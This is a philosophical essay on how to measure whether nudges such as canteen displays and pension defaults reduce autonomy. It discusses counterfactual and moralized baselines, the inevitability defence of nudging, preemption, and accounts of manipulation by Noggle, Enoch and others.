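The measured effect of an influence depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that 60% of diners choose salad when a canteen puts it at eye level. If the canteen placed the dishes at random, 45% would choose salad. If it put chips at eye level, 30% would. If it placed the dishes at random and handed out a leaflet about nutrition, 50% would.

| What the canteen would otherwise have done | Share choosing salad | Effect of putting salad at eye level |
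|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 45% | +15 points |
| Chips at eye level | 30% | +30 points |
| Leaflet, with random placement | 50% | +10 points |

The display is the same in every row. A critic might complain that it changed the lunches of nearly a third of the diners, and a manager might reply that it made a difference of only ten points. The two may still agree about every fact in the table.

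If chips have been at eye level for years, the salad display has an effect of 30 points compared with what diners expect. Compared with what would happen if the manager had no intention to sell salad and placed the dishes arbitrarily, the effect is 15 points. If diners had a right to information and to no further steering, the comparison is with the leaflet, and the effect is 10 points. The effect relative to each baseline depends on the details of the case. In a canteen that has always kept its salad at eye level, the display has no effect compared with what diners expect.

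They also depend on how far back we go in removing the manager's decisions. Suppose he had moved the chips to eye level a year earlier to increase sales. Removing only his latest decision leaves the chips there and gives an effect of 30 points. Removing both decisions leaves random placement and gives an effect of 15. The manager should not get full credit for undoing his own work. Zimmerman's theory of coercive offers contains a similar idea. As Kiener describes it, an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from being in a better situation. An employer might, for example, offer a woman a poorly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. Her situation just before the offer is a poor baseline because the employer helped to make it bad.

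The figure for random placement needs care too. Suppose the kitchen tosses a coin each morning to decide whether salad or chips go at eye level. On half the days 60% choose salad and on the other half 30% do, which averages 45%. No diner ever meets a random counter, though. On any given day she sees one dish or the other at eye level. If the coin would have put the salad there anyway, the manager's decision changed nothing that day. If it would have put the chips there, his decision made a difference of 30 points. The 15 points are the average of 0 and 30, which is a sensible way to judge a policy over a year but doesn't describe what would have happened to one woman on one Tuesday. (That some dish has to be at eye level is also the starting point for the claim that nudging is inevitable, a separate dispute.)

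We also can't tell from the percentages which diners the display affected. Among 100 diners, at least 30 must choose salad because it is at eye level instead of chips. But if the prominence of the salad puts some people off, as many as 60 might switch to salad while 30 switch away from it, and the totals would be the same.

### Different lunches, same autonomy

In the simplest case, nobody is put off a food because it is placed in front of them. Then, whichever layout is used, 30 diners take salad, 40 take chips, and 30 take whatever is in front. The layout changes only what this last group eats. On a reasons-based theory, their autonomy may not change. On an endorsement theory, it may increase for those who were trying to eat better and decrease for those who like chips and don't regret eating them. The 30-point effect on lunches is compatible with all of these results.

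The autonomy of the 70 diners whose lunch stayed the same may also have changed. For example, a woman who would otherwise have looked along the whole counter, thought about her afternoon and picked the salad might just pick up the salad in front of her and go to the till. Her choice would add nothing to the 30 points, even though she deliberated for less time.

Information can have the reverse pattern. The leaflet raises the share choosing salad by only 5 percentage points compared with random placement alone. But suppose 40 diners in 100 read it and think about what they want, and most of them then choose what they would have chosen anyway. Several now know the chips are salty and have decided the salt doesn't matter to them. A manager who ranks his measures by how many people change their lunch would put the display above the leaflet, but one who cares about how well people decide would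 probably put the leaflet first.

To test for an effect on autonomy, a researcher could give the diners a reason to change their minds, such as a notice that the salad was made yesterday, and count how many it puts off. If the notice puts off 20 in 100 diners both with random placement and with the salad at eye level, there is no sign that the display made people less responsive to that reason. If it puts off 20 with random placement but only 5 with the display, even though more diners choose salad with the display and so more could be put off, the display has probably made them less responsive. This test covers only one reason and one theory of autonomy. The researcher also has to specify the alternative to the display, because diners who had read the leaflet might respond to the notice differently from both of these groups.

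### If every arrangement reduces autonomy

If an influence can be compared with any possible alternative, every influence may seem to reduce autonomy. *Are markets coercive?*, published in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in 2026, raises this kind of objection against Robert Hale, a law professor who argued in 1923 that private property is a form of coercion. Owners can exclude other people from what they own, and the state will use force to support them. In the paper's reconstruction of his argument, Hale compared people's options under private property with their options under other possible institutions. But every institution restricts somebody's options compared with some alternative. Private ownership excludes non-owners, for example, and collective ownership stops individuals from using things as they please. Hale accepted that transferring property rights from one group to another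 shifts coercion without increasing or reducing it.

*Are markets coercive?* calls this position "baseline nihilism". If the amount of coercion is always the same, the concept of coercion can't help anyone choose between Sweden and North Korea. It also covers cases where few people would want to apply it. A woman's right to her own body is a state-backed right to exclude others, so by Hale's reasoning she coerces a dying patient when she refuses to give him a kidney.

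The same problem could arise for autonomy. Whatever the canteen does, its diners would deliberate better under some other arrangement, perhaps one with a longer lunch break or a dietician at the till. If "reduces autonomy" means "leaves people less autonomous than some possible alternative would", then every canteen, school and newspaper reduces autonomy, and the complaint against the salad display is true but pointless.

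The obvious reply is to compare with a particular alternative instead of "some possible alternative". Compared with random placement, some displays make people less responsive to reasons and others don't, so the claim can be false. One person can also gain autonomy without anyone else losing it, as when a leaflet helps a diner think. One arrangement can therefore leave everyone more autonomous than another would, even if we can imagine a third that would leave them more autonomous still.

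Why should random placement be the comparison? *Are markets coercive?* discusses whether Hale could similarly exempt people's powers over their own bodies because those powers are natural and not created by law. It argues that exempting them on this ground already involves a moral judgment about which exclusions are legitimate. Someone who treats random placement or last year's counter as the neutral starting point may likewise have assumed that it was acceptable. But a baseline can have a factual justification. If the manager had two plans on his desk and chose one, the other is what would have happened otherwise, even if both plans were disgraceful. Our values may explain why we care about the difference between the plans, but they don't determine how large it is.

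*Are markets coercive?* proposes to identify coercion without moral premises and then judge how much each instance matters by the importance of the options lost, the alternatives that remain and the directness of the compulsion. A worker in a town with one employer and subsistence wages suffers coercion that matters a great deal, while a worker with many possible employers and unemployment insurance suffers some that matters much less. One could judge losses of autonomy the same way, so that a display that shortens a decision about lunch would matter less than a form that hurries people through a mortgage. Zimmerman instead excludes trivial cases by counting a proposal as coercive only if it makes someone considerably worse off. He admits he can't say exactly where that threshold lies, and he is unsure about a man who threatens to throw ink on someone's $200 white blazer unless they pay him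 $199.

Separating the loss from its importance is sensible, but one of the paper's arguments for doing so is doubtful. The paper claims that leading theories of coercion, including Wertheimer's, agree that one can identify coercion without relying on prior moral entitlements. This is hard to reconcile with Wertheimer's use of such entitlements to set the baseline. Grading losses by importance also doesn't settle which alternative to compare with. Two people can agree that mortgages matter more than lunches and still disagree about whether a particular mortgage form reduced anyone's autonomy, because one compares it with last year's form and the other with a conversation with an adviser.

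### If the baseline contains the verdict

A moralized baseline avoids the problem of endless alternatives by ruling out all but the one a person had a right to. The objection is that a critic who uses it assumes what she set out to show. Zimmerman makes this point about wages. Socialists and defenders of the free market argue about whether low wages coerce workers because both think coercion counts against an economic system. If coercing people means violating their rights, the two sides have to settle whether the system is just before they can tell whether it is coercive, and Zimmerman remarks that by then nobody would care. A critic who says the canteen's display is wrong because it reduces autonomy faces the same problem. If "reduces autonomy" means "leaves people with less autonomy than they had a right to", she has given no independent reason for thinking the display wrong.

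Moralized baselines, which compare a person's situation with what he was entitled to, can also hide losses that somebody was justified in causing. Kiener notes that, on non-moralized views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces his victim, though the officer is within her rights. Suppose a hospital justifiably sedates a violent patient, who can then hardly govern himself for six hours. If he had no right to remain unsedated, a moralized baseline shows no loss, and the doctors would have nothing to weigh against the safety of the ward.

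Defenders of moralized baselines can answer the charge of circularity when the entitlement has an independent source. B's right to free medicine comes from the rules of a public service, and one can establish it without deciding whether the pharmacist coerced him. Similarly, a diner's right to an accurate calorie count might come from food law or from an ordinary duty of honesty. The argument becomes circular only if the right is a right not to have one's autonomy reduced. This answer works well for lies and broken rules, but it helps less with shelf placement and defaults, where people disagree about what anyone is entitled to.

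Garnett's more general answer is that the word "coercion" covers two concepts. One refers to a kind of wrong, and people use it to argue that a contract is void or that someone deserves less blame. Garnett accepts a moralized account of this concept. The other refers to something bad in a person's life, which can occur even if nobody has violated her rights. He describes someone in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who did nothing to cause the poverty. The seller had no right to the buyer's money, so on a moralized account the buyer doesn't coerce him. Many people think the buyer does coerce him, and Garnett thinks they are noticing coercion in the second sense rather than the first.

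Garnett points out, following Stephen Darwall, that autonomy has a similar double role. A child who has to eat her broccoli misses out on the good of deciding for herself, but her parents may reasonably think that her health matters more. Forcing a competent adult to eat broccoli deprives her of the same good and also violates her right to decide for herself. Someone who says "this reduced her autonomy" may therefore be reporting a loss or making a complaint. We can find out whether there was a loss by comparing her with how she would otherwise have been, but to find out whether she has a complaint, we need to know what she had a right to.

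A person can have less autonomy than she has a right to even if the influence didn't reduce it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that a diner choosing her lunch has a right to autonomy of 0.6, on the same invented scale as before. She gets ten minutes to eat and none of the food has labels, so she would be at 0.5 however the food was displayed. She has less autonomy than she has a right to, but the display didn't cause the shortfall, and she should complain about the ten minutes and the missing labels. Another diner works for a firm with long lunch breaks and excellent labels. She would have been at 0.9, but a distracting display brings her down to 0.7. The display has reduced her autonomy, though she still has more than she has a right to.

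## When another influence would have operated anyway

A canteen manager who puts salad at eye level can tell his critics that something has to go there. If he had not put salad there, chips or whatever the kitchen finished first would have influenced diners instead. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler turned this answer into a general defence of nudging.

### The argument from inevitability

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the dishes to leave customers best off, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own, or she could arrange them at random. Hardly anyone would recommend the random arrangement or the fattening one. Opponents of paternalism would want her to follow the customers' own choices, but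 Sunstein and Thaler think she often can't, because many customers have no firm preference among the dishes until they see them laid out. They conclude that asking how to influence people is more useful than asking whether to influence them.

Sunstein (2024) makes the same point about shops, menus, websites and television channels. Every television station needs a number, and people are more likely to pick one numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort.

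Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, doubts that we can avoid influencing people by giving them information and leaving the decision to them. Any presentation of the information has to end with something, and what comes last may affect the decision. Lichtenberg retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon. Early in his career, Simon defended Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper in her sixties accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She hoped he would tell her whether to accept a plea deal, but he insisted that the decision was hers. He went through the advantages of the deal, then the disadvantages, and ended by remarking that it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but he left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and dropped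 the remark about justice. This time she took the deal.

Sunstein and Thaler were mainly concerned with welfare. To reach a conclusion about autonomy, someone defending the manager would need premises like these:

1. Someone has to arrange the options or leave their arrangement to chance.
2. Every arrangement influences what some people choose.
3. So without the manager's deliberate arrangement, another one would have influenced the diners.
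4. An influence reduces a diner's autonomy only if she would have been more autonomous without it.
5. A diner is as autonomous under the deliberate arrangement as she would have been under its replacement.
6. So the deliberate arrangement takes no autonomy away from her.

The fourth premise introduces a counterfactual baseline of the subtraction kind, which removes the manager's plan to sell salad but keeps the counter in place.

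The argument is persuasive mostly because of its first three premises, which are hard to deny for shelves and menus. They don't support the fifth, though. Even if every menu will influence a diner, one may influence her more than another. Mrs. Jones was going to hear the considerations in some order. But Simon thought she prized her dignity, so an endorsement theorist might well think that the advice ending on justice left her closer to deciding by her own values than the advice ending on jail.

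The first premise also covers fewer nudges than it seems to. Food has to go somewhere, but a shopping cart doesn't need a mirror. A pension form doesn't need a default either, since an employer can require each new employee to choose. Sunstein and Thaler reply that some people don't want to choose, and that forcing them to is itself coercive and in one respect paternalistic. They may be right, but then they are defending the default as better than the alternative and can no longer call it unavoidable.

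### What the replies establish

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that nudges can do little to reduce anyone's autonomy because people can easily resist them. Kipper (2021), in *Irresistible Nudges, Inevitable Nudges, and the Freedom to Choose*, rejects both this argument and the one from inevitability. How easily someone can resist a nudge depends on her current situation, such as whether one form gets her out of the pension plan, and an easy way out doesn't help much if she never notices that there is anything to resist. The inevitability argument depends instead on what would have happened otherwise.

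Kipper also asks what happens to autonomy and freedom if nudges become more effective, more common and better tailored to individuals, for example through better information technology. The inevitability of some influence offers little reassurance about such nudges. A manager who places dishes at random would still influence a diner, but wouldn't be using a record of the days on which she gives in to cake. If the tailored counter makes her less responsive to reasons than the random one would have, it reduces her autonomy by the same comparison that the inevitability defence relies on.

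The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation argues against the defence with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so full that he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. By analogy, the fact that people always face some non-rational influence doesn't excuse using it on them deliberately. The entry credits Thomas Douglas and Massimo Renzo with similar arguments.

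The story is a counterexample to the view that any influence is acceptable if some influence was coming anyway. It is less effective against the ordinary counterfactual comparison, which already counts against Jones because his rival would otherwise have stayed on the train. To challenge that comparison, we would have to change the story so that the crowd was about to push the rival out at the same stop. Jones would then make no difference to whether the rival is late, but he would still seem to wrong him by shoving him off the train to gain an advantage. This suggests that Jones can wrong his rival without leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

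*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length from a 2010 essay on nudging by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They take autonomy to be the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation, and they think that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion diminishes it. But they concede that if someone would have been subject to similar foibles without the nudge, what she does is arguably no less her own. They contrast a school cafeteria, where the position of the dishes would sway some students however the staff laid them out, with an imaginary subliminal message that gets television viewers to brush their teeth. The message threatens the viewers' ability to choose well more than their own carelessness about their teeth does, so the counterfactual comparison shows a loss of autonomy in their case, but it may show none in the cafeteria.

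Hausman and Welch object that even in the cafeteria, calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another". Whether this reduces autonomy depends on the theory. A student who would have taken whatever was in front of her is no less responsive to reasons because somebody planned what that would be. But on relational accounts that require independence from other people's control, she may be less autonomous, since someone's plan, rather than chance, now determines what she takes. Hausman and Welch also have an objection that doesn't depend on any loss of autonomy. They think a government that systematically exploits its citizens' flaws treats them disrespectfully, even if it leaves their ability to decide much as it was.

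Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, thinks most of these critics are worried about the relation between the nudger and the person nudged. He calls this relation alien control, meaning that one agent has the power to influence another's life and the other does not control that power. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cabinet, on the understanding that he can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes with what he eats but does not impose her will on him, because he still controls the arrangement. Schmidt argues that public nudging can also avoid alien control if it is transparent and under democratic control. If so, a nudge can be intentional without subjecting anyone to another's will.

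Douglas (2022) raises a different objection in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, which is that the defence proves too much. In the version he examines, an intervention wrongs nobody if all its influences on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway. He imagines cafeteria staff spraying the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Many philosophers would think this wrongs the customers. But the customers' body chemistry would have influenced their choices anyway, as it does when salty food makes them thirsty. The spray replaces one chemical influence with another, just as the salad display replaces one layout with another, so the defence applies to both.

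An obvious response is that the spray would be stronger or feel different, but Douglas answers that staff could use a weaker drug, and that shelf displays differ in these ways too. Salad on the eye-level shelf may well have a somewhat stronger pull than the bottled water that staff would otherwise have put there to save time. A better response is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. But philosophers usually derive the right to bodily integrity from a deeper right to personal autonomy or sovereignty, and critics say that nudges infringe that deeper right as well. Douglas allows that someone may yet explain the difference. Until then, anyone who relies on substitution to excuse the display has to say why it doesn't also excuse the spray.

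None of this shows that either the display or the spray reduces autonomy. Douglas comes closer to showing a loss when he discusses the direction of an influence. Suppose a customer weakly but autonomously prefers unhealthy food, and without the nudge he would have found it at eye level. The nudge steers him away from the food he prefers, while the old layout would have steered him toward it. On an endorsement theory, he may well have less autonomy than he would have had without the nudge. The argument from inevitability can't rule this out, because a nudge that never changed the direction of influence would be pointless.

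### Two nudgers and one choice

Defenders could limit their claim to cases in which someone else would have intentionally steered the person towards the same choice. Douglas considers this and calls it a major concession, since it would leave almost all nudges undefended. But the defence ought to be strongest in the few cases that remain. The other influence would have been just as intentional and would have pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to see what the person has lost.

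Suppose that Iris, who runs the personnel office of a small firm, preselects the Harbour fund on the pension form. The fund's sales agent also has access to the form and would have preselected the fund that evening if Iris had not. Tom, a new employee, signs the form without reading it. If nobody had preselected a fund, he would have had to read about all three on offer and pick one. Suppose his autonomy in this choice is 0.7 if he has to pick and 0.4 if he signs a form that someone else has filled in. As before, the numbers are invented.

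| | Agent leaves the form alone | Agent preselects Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris leaves the form alone** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Iris preselects Harbour** | 0.4 (what happened) | 0.4 |

If Iris had held back, the agent would have stepped in and Tom would still have been at 0.4, so the counterfactual difference Iris made is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. By this measure, she didn't reduce Tom's autonomy, even though she steered him into the Harbour fund. The agent didn't reduce it either, because he did nothing.

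Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one influence produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. The same problem arises when both influences operate at once. Suppose Iris preselects the fund, the agent prints "recommended" beside it, and either alone would have been enough to get Tom's signature. Iris and the agent can then each truthfully say that Tom would have signed without their help.

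Counterfactual accounts of harm have the same problem. On the simplest account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If a thief takes a woman's bicycle at noon, and another thief would have taken it five minutes later, the first thief seems to have deprived her of only five minutes' use. The second thief never touched the bicycle, so nobody seems to be responsible for the rest of her loss.

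One solution is to assess the influences together. If neither Iris nor the agent had been ready to preselect a fund, Tom would have been at 0.7, so together they account for a loss of 0.3. Derek Parfit proposed something similar for harm. On his view, people can act wrongly because they belong to a group that together harms someone, and the group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could also include the firm's caterer, since Tom would still have been at 0.7 if all three had acted differently.

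Joint assessment works quite well when Iris and the agent both tamper with the form. When only Iris does, it puts the agent in the group that reduced Tom's autonomy, even though the agent only waited. That seems wrong, however bad his intentions were. Joint assessment also fails in the canteen, where the inevitability argument began. We can imagine a pension form with no defaults, but we can't imagine a canteen counter with no arrangement, so there is no level of autonomy to subtract from.

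The other repair is to ask which influence actually caused the choice. One way to find out is to hold fixed what the agent in fact did, which was nothing, and then remove what Iris did:

- ordinary comparison: *A*(Iris acts, agent doesn't) − *A*(Iris doesn't, agent does) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0
- with the agent's conduct held fixed: *A*(Iris acts, agent doesn't) − *A*(neither acts) = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3

This test correctly identifies Iris as responsible, because Tom accepted Iris's default and the agent's readiness to set one played no part in his signing. The test needs adjusting if both Iris and the agent act, because holding the agent's conduct fixed then leaves the agent's recommendation in place, and the difference is zero again. To count either of them as a cause, we would have to imagine that something that really happened did not, and theorists of causation disagree about when to allow that.

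We can know who caused the choice without knowing whether Tom should be glad of it. Suppose the agent would have preselected the same fund and also made staff telephone three offices to get out of it, leaving Tom at 0.2. On the causal test, which holds the agent's actual conduct fixed, Iris still lowers his score by 0.3, but on the ordinary comparison she raises it by 0.2. Both results are right, since she steered him and he would have been worse off if she hadn't. Tom needs the causal test to know whom to ask for an explanation. Iris should use the ordinary comparison when deciding whether to preselect the fund, though she could also try revoking the agent's access.

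A relational theorist can object to the agent without showing that he caused anything. On the republican view of freedom that Schmidt discusses, someone else's power over a person can make that person unfree even if it is never used. The agent could have changed Tom's form whenever he liked, and Tom had no say. That was true whether or not Iris acted first.

### Nudging against other nudges

Public officials are often in Iris's position, because companies are already steering the people officials want to help. Ivanković and Engelen (2023), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, argue that critics who worry about government nudges should worry more about business nudges. They count any deliberate use of mental shortcuts to influence people as a "nudge", whether or not it is meant to benefit them. Government nudges are supposed to be mild, publicly justifiable, and respectful of people's interests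 as they see them. A supermarket doesn't have to follow these principles when it keeps its milk at the back so that customers have to walk past everything else. Businesses also "stack" their nudges, using so many that people can't cope with them all.

Ivanković and Engelen's examples include Dan Ariely's experiment with subscriptions to *The Economist*. When offered web access for $59 or print and web together for $125, 32 of 100 students chose the combined package. When the list also included print alone for $125, which hardly anyone would want, 84 of 100 chose the combined package. The print-only option made the package look like a bargain. The publisher could have left that option off the list, so nobody could defend its influence as inevitable.

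If Ivanković and Engelen are right about how much businesses steer people, someone whom a government doesn't nudge will seldom decide undisturbed. A public nudge may then replace a private one. Schmidt argues that democratically controlled public nudges can often contain companies' power to nudge people in opaque ways, and that anyone who objects to alien control should therefore usually want more public nudging. Suppose a law sets the default for sharing personal data, which each company used to set for itself. A customer who never opens the settings is no more responsive to reasons than before. But if the law meets Schmidt's conditions, she and her fellow citizens now control the power that steers her, which is a gain on a relational account.

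A counter-nudge is meant to cancel the other influence without removing it, as with the canteen display that offset part of the snack advertising. It can cancel the effect on total sales without cancelling the effect on the people who buy. Suppose an advertisement moves 20 diners in 100 from salad to chips, and a display moves 20 from chips to salad, so sales return to their earlier levels. If the display works on the same 20 diners, they are back to eating salad, but perhaps only because the display influenced them more strongly than the advertisement did, and they might take the salad even after reading a notice that it was a day old. If it works on a different 20, then 40 people are now eating something they would not have chosen had there been neither the advertisement nor the display.

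Whether a counter-nudge restores any autonomy therefore depends on how it works. A display that reminds a diner of something she cares about may well restore some, but one that only adds to the competing nudges might change what she eats and nothing else. Hausman and Welch mention measures that seem safer for autonomy, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase, which counteracts haste without pushing the buyer to keep or return the goods. A government that responds to many market nudges by adding its own may improve what people buy and still make it harder for them to think.

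### Refusing to nudge

Neil Levy goes further and argues that refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy. He denies that well-designed nudges bypass reasoning, though critics and defenders of nudging usually agree that nudges do and disagree about how much that matters. He thinks well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to such reasons, even if the person is not aware of it. For example, a new employee who stays with a default may reasonably be treating it as a sign of what her employer recommends. On this view, someone who refuses to nudge her withholds a good reason from her.

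Ballot order is a hard case for Levy. Candidates at the top of the list get a small advantage, and in Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters have to number every candidate, an estimated 0.7% of votes are numbered straight down the list. Australian officials draw the order by lot, so a place at the top is no reason to vote for a candidate. Levy accepts this but argues that the mental process involved may still be a reasoning process, because a process can have the function of tracking reasons and still go wrong when the order of a list is random.

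In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022), Douglas responds much as he did to the substitution defence. He argues that if Levy is right that nudges give reasons, then so do some interventions on people's brains without their consent. Critics of such interventions would have to find another objection to them, and defenders of nudging would have to decide whether they are comfortable with a defence that also applies to those interventions.

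Even if Levy is right about reasons, it doesn't follow that everyone who fails to nudge reduces someone's autonomy. Suppose a patient misses an appointment she wanted to keep because the hospital didn't send a reminder. A reminder from the hospital would have helped her act on her own plans, but so would one from her neighbour, and nobody would say that the neighbour reduced her autonomy. To single out the hospital, we need something more, such as a promise to send reminders or a practice that patients had come to rely on. The comparison then depends on what she was entitled to or could normally expect, as well as on what would have happened if someone had helped.

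Levy's claim is easier to defend where somebody has to arrange the options anyway. A canteen manager who draws lots for the eye-level shelf still intervenes, because his draw puts one dish there and keeps the others off it. If putting the salad there would have made his diners more responsive to their own reasons, he has left them less autonomous than they would otherwise have been, by the same comparison that Sunstein and Thaler's defenders use to argue that the manager who chose the salad did not reduce autonomy.

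## Judging the influence by how it works

When Iris preselected the Harbour fund, Tom signed a form he hadn't read, and he would have signed the same form if the sales agent had filled it in. Someone who thinks Iris treated him badly may not care what the agent would have done. Iris got Tom's signature by counting on him not to read, and we can say so without comparing him to how he was before or how he would have been without her. Many philosophers try to judge influences this way, by how they work. If they succeed, critics of a nudge may not have to choose a baseline.

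### Four accounts of manipulation

Most of this work is about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation starts with tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as nagging someone, making her feel guilty, threatening to sulk, or getting her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on advice. A definition ought to explain what these tactics have in common, but each of the main proposed definitions fits some much better than others.

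One proposal defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes viewers want a Coke without any deliberation. But the definition excludes guilt trips. A man who tells his sister that their mother will be heartbroken if she stays away at Christmas gives her something to deliberate about. Broadening the definition to include any non-rational influence would make it cover too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may frighten a smoker without telling him anything new, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives the panel almost no evidence about how she will work. Few people would call either manipulation.

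Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold instead that "manipulation is hidden influence". On their view, a manipulator influences someone in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the surgeon's patient who hears only the survival rate, since she probably doesn't know that the wording matters. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because a person can't reflect critically on an influence she doesn't notice. A counterexample is a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since they know what he is doing and how it is working on them. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention is what has to be hidden, but the parents know the teenager's intention too.

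In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the clearest example, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. Guilt trips also count as manipulation if the guilt is excessive. But a boy who takes up smoking under pressure from his friends may have no faulty belief or emotion, since he is right to think they will look down on him if he refuses.

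Peer pressure is a central case for those who treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Not all manipulation is pressure, however, because someone can manipulate by pure misdirection, without making any option worse. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

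Noggle has since tried to bring trickery and pressure together. In his 2025 account, all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, which is one made against one's own better judgement. It isn't clear that the doctor's patient makes either mistake, since she may sensibly judge that his goodwill is worth a pill. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. These include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, and departing from what we would expect in the situation.

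The last of Cohen's features is a baseline much like Nozick's normal and expected course of events. Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulators use non-rational means that affect deliberation "for the worse" also needs a baseline, because the deliberation must be worse than something. Noggle's early account does better at avoiding one. Othello's belief that his wife is unfaithful is false regardless of how well informed he was before he listened to Iago. And Iago still made him jealous, even if gossip would have made him just as jealous by the end of the week.

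An account of this sort can therefore identify a manipulator even in cases of preemption, but it doesn't show whether the target lost any autonomy, or how much. The Stanford entry gives the example of Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Someone who thinks that manipulation always undermines autonomy could say that Irving reduces Tonya's for an evening and increases it over the year. That may be true, but the reduction and the increase each need a baseline.

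### Enoch's missing link

A more ambitious idea is that the process can itself be a defect in a person's autonomy, even when it leaves her free to choose and she chooses what she most deeply wants. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch first separates two values: "sovereignty", which is having the final say over what one does, and "non-alienation", which is living in line with one's deep commitments. When a man who cares about his diet gives in to a dessert, he has sovereignty because nobody forced him, but his choice conflicts with his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the outcome fits the man's commitments better, but he no longer has the final say. Each case lacks something we want from autonomy, so Enoch thinks we need both values.

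A diner keeps kosher, cares about doing so, and is weak-willed around bacon. The canteen owner knows that people tend to take what is at eye level, so he puts the bacon lower down. The diner could still take it with no extra effort, but he doesn't. He has sovereignty and non-alienation, yet Enoch thinks the owner's treatment of him falls short of how autonomous people would ideally deal with each other.

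He explains the shortfall by comparing the diner with an archer. A skilled archer might shoot well but hit the bullseye only by luck, whereas the full achievement is to hit it because of her skill. Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge in terms of intellectual abilities, say something similar about belief. Someone who reasons well but arrives at the truth by luck doesn't know it, because knowledge requires being right as a result of reasoning well. Enoch proposes that full autonomy likewise requires a person to live by her commitments because she had the final say.

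| Case | Has the final say? | Acts on his commitments? | Acts on them because he had the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter eats the dessert | Yes | No | No |
| Son takes the dessert away | No | Yes | No |
| Diner resists bacon at eye level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner puts the bacon lower down | Yes | Yes | Only in part, or not at all |

If someone asks why the diner in the third row didn't take the bacon, a good answer is that it was up to him and he keeps kosher. In the fourth row, the same answer would leave out the owner. Enoch says the nudge "severs" the link between the two values without damaging either.

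It follows that every effective nudge, with at most a rare exception, involves some shortfall in autonomy. Enoch applies this to canteens that announce their nudges on a sign at the door, and to a man who keeps his chocolate in the department office so that he will eat less of it. The man would have achieved more by keeping the chocolate on his desk and eating it in moderation. But what he does need not be wrong, since Enoch thinks a nudge is wrong, other things being equal, only if the nudger owes it to the person to avoid this kind of shortfall. Someone who waits until after a good dinner to suggest a holiday to his partner may owe her that, but it is less clear what a canteen owes its customers. Entitlements therefore help determine whether the person has a complaint, as they did for Garnett, but not whether there is a shortfall in autonomy.

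### Singling out the nudge

Enoch accepts the starting point of the argument from inevitability. He denies that there is a nudge-free baseline, because bacon has no natural place in a canteen and a pension form has no natural default. But many things helped to bring about the diner's choice, perhaps including the temperature of the room and a kind word from a colleague that morning. If the position of the bacon spoils the diner's achievement, Enoch has to explain why these other influences don't.

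Enoch answers that the missing link is explanatory, and that a good explanation doesn't list every cause. If someone asks why a barn burned down, we mention the match and take the oxygen for granted. If a fire starts in a laboratory that is supposed to keep oxygen out, we might take the sparks for granted and mention the leak. A good explanation mentions the causes that are salient in the context, which usually include the owner's plan to influence the diner but not the kind word.

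Intention matters for the same reason. Suppose another owner puts the bacon in the same low place because the tray happens to fit there. The diner is just as likely to leave it, but Enoch thinks the diner's autonomy suffers less or not at all, because the position of the bacon will seldom be worth mentioning. This lets Enoch treat nudges as special without relying on a nudge-free canteen. He doesn't strictly require intention, because he wants to allow for "structural" nudges that are part of a social arrangement and nobody in particular planned.

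The test may count too many influences as reducing autonomy. Suppose a colleague tells the diner that a dish contains bacon, so he doesn't eat it. Any good explanation of his choice will mention the colleague, but she has hardly interfered with his autonomy. Enoch replies that the way she told him plays no part in the explanation, and that she gave him information to reason with rather than bypassing his reasoning. He admits that this adds a condition to his account. The condition is reasonable, but it brings back the idea of bypassing reason, which nobody has managed to define in a way that fits the cases.

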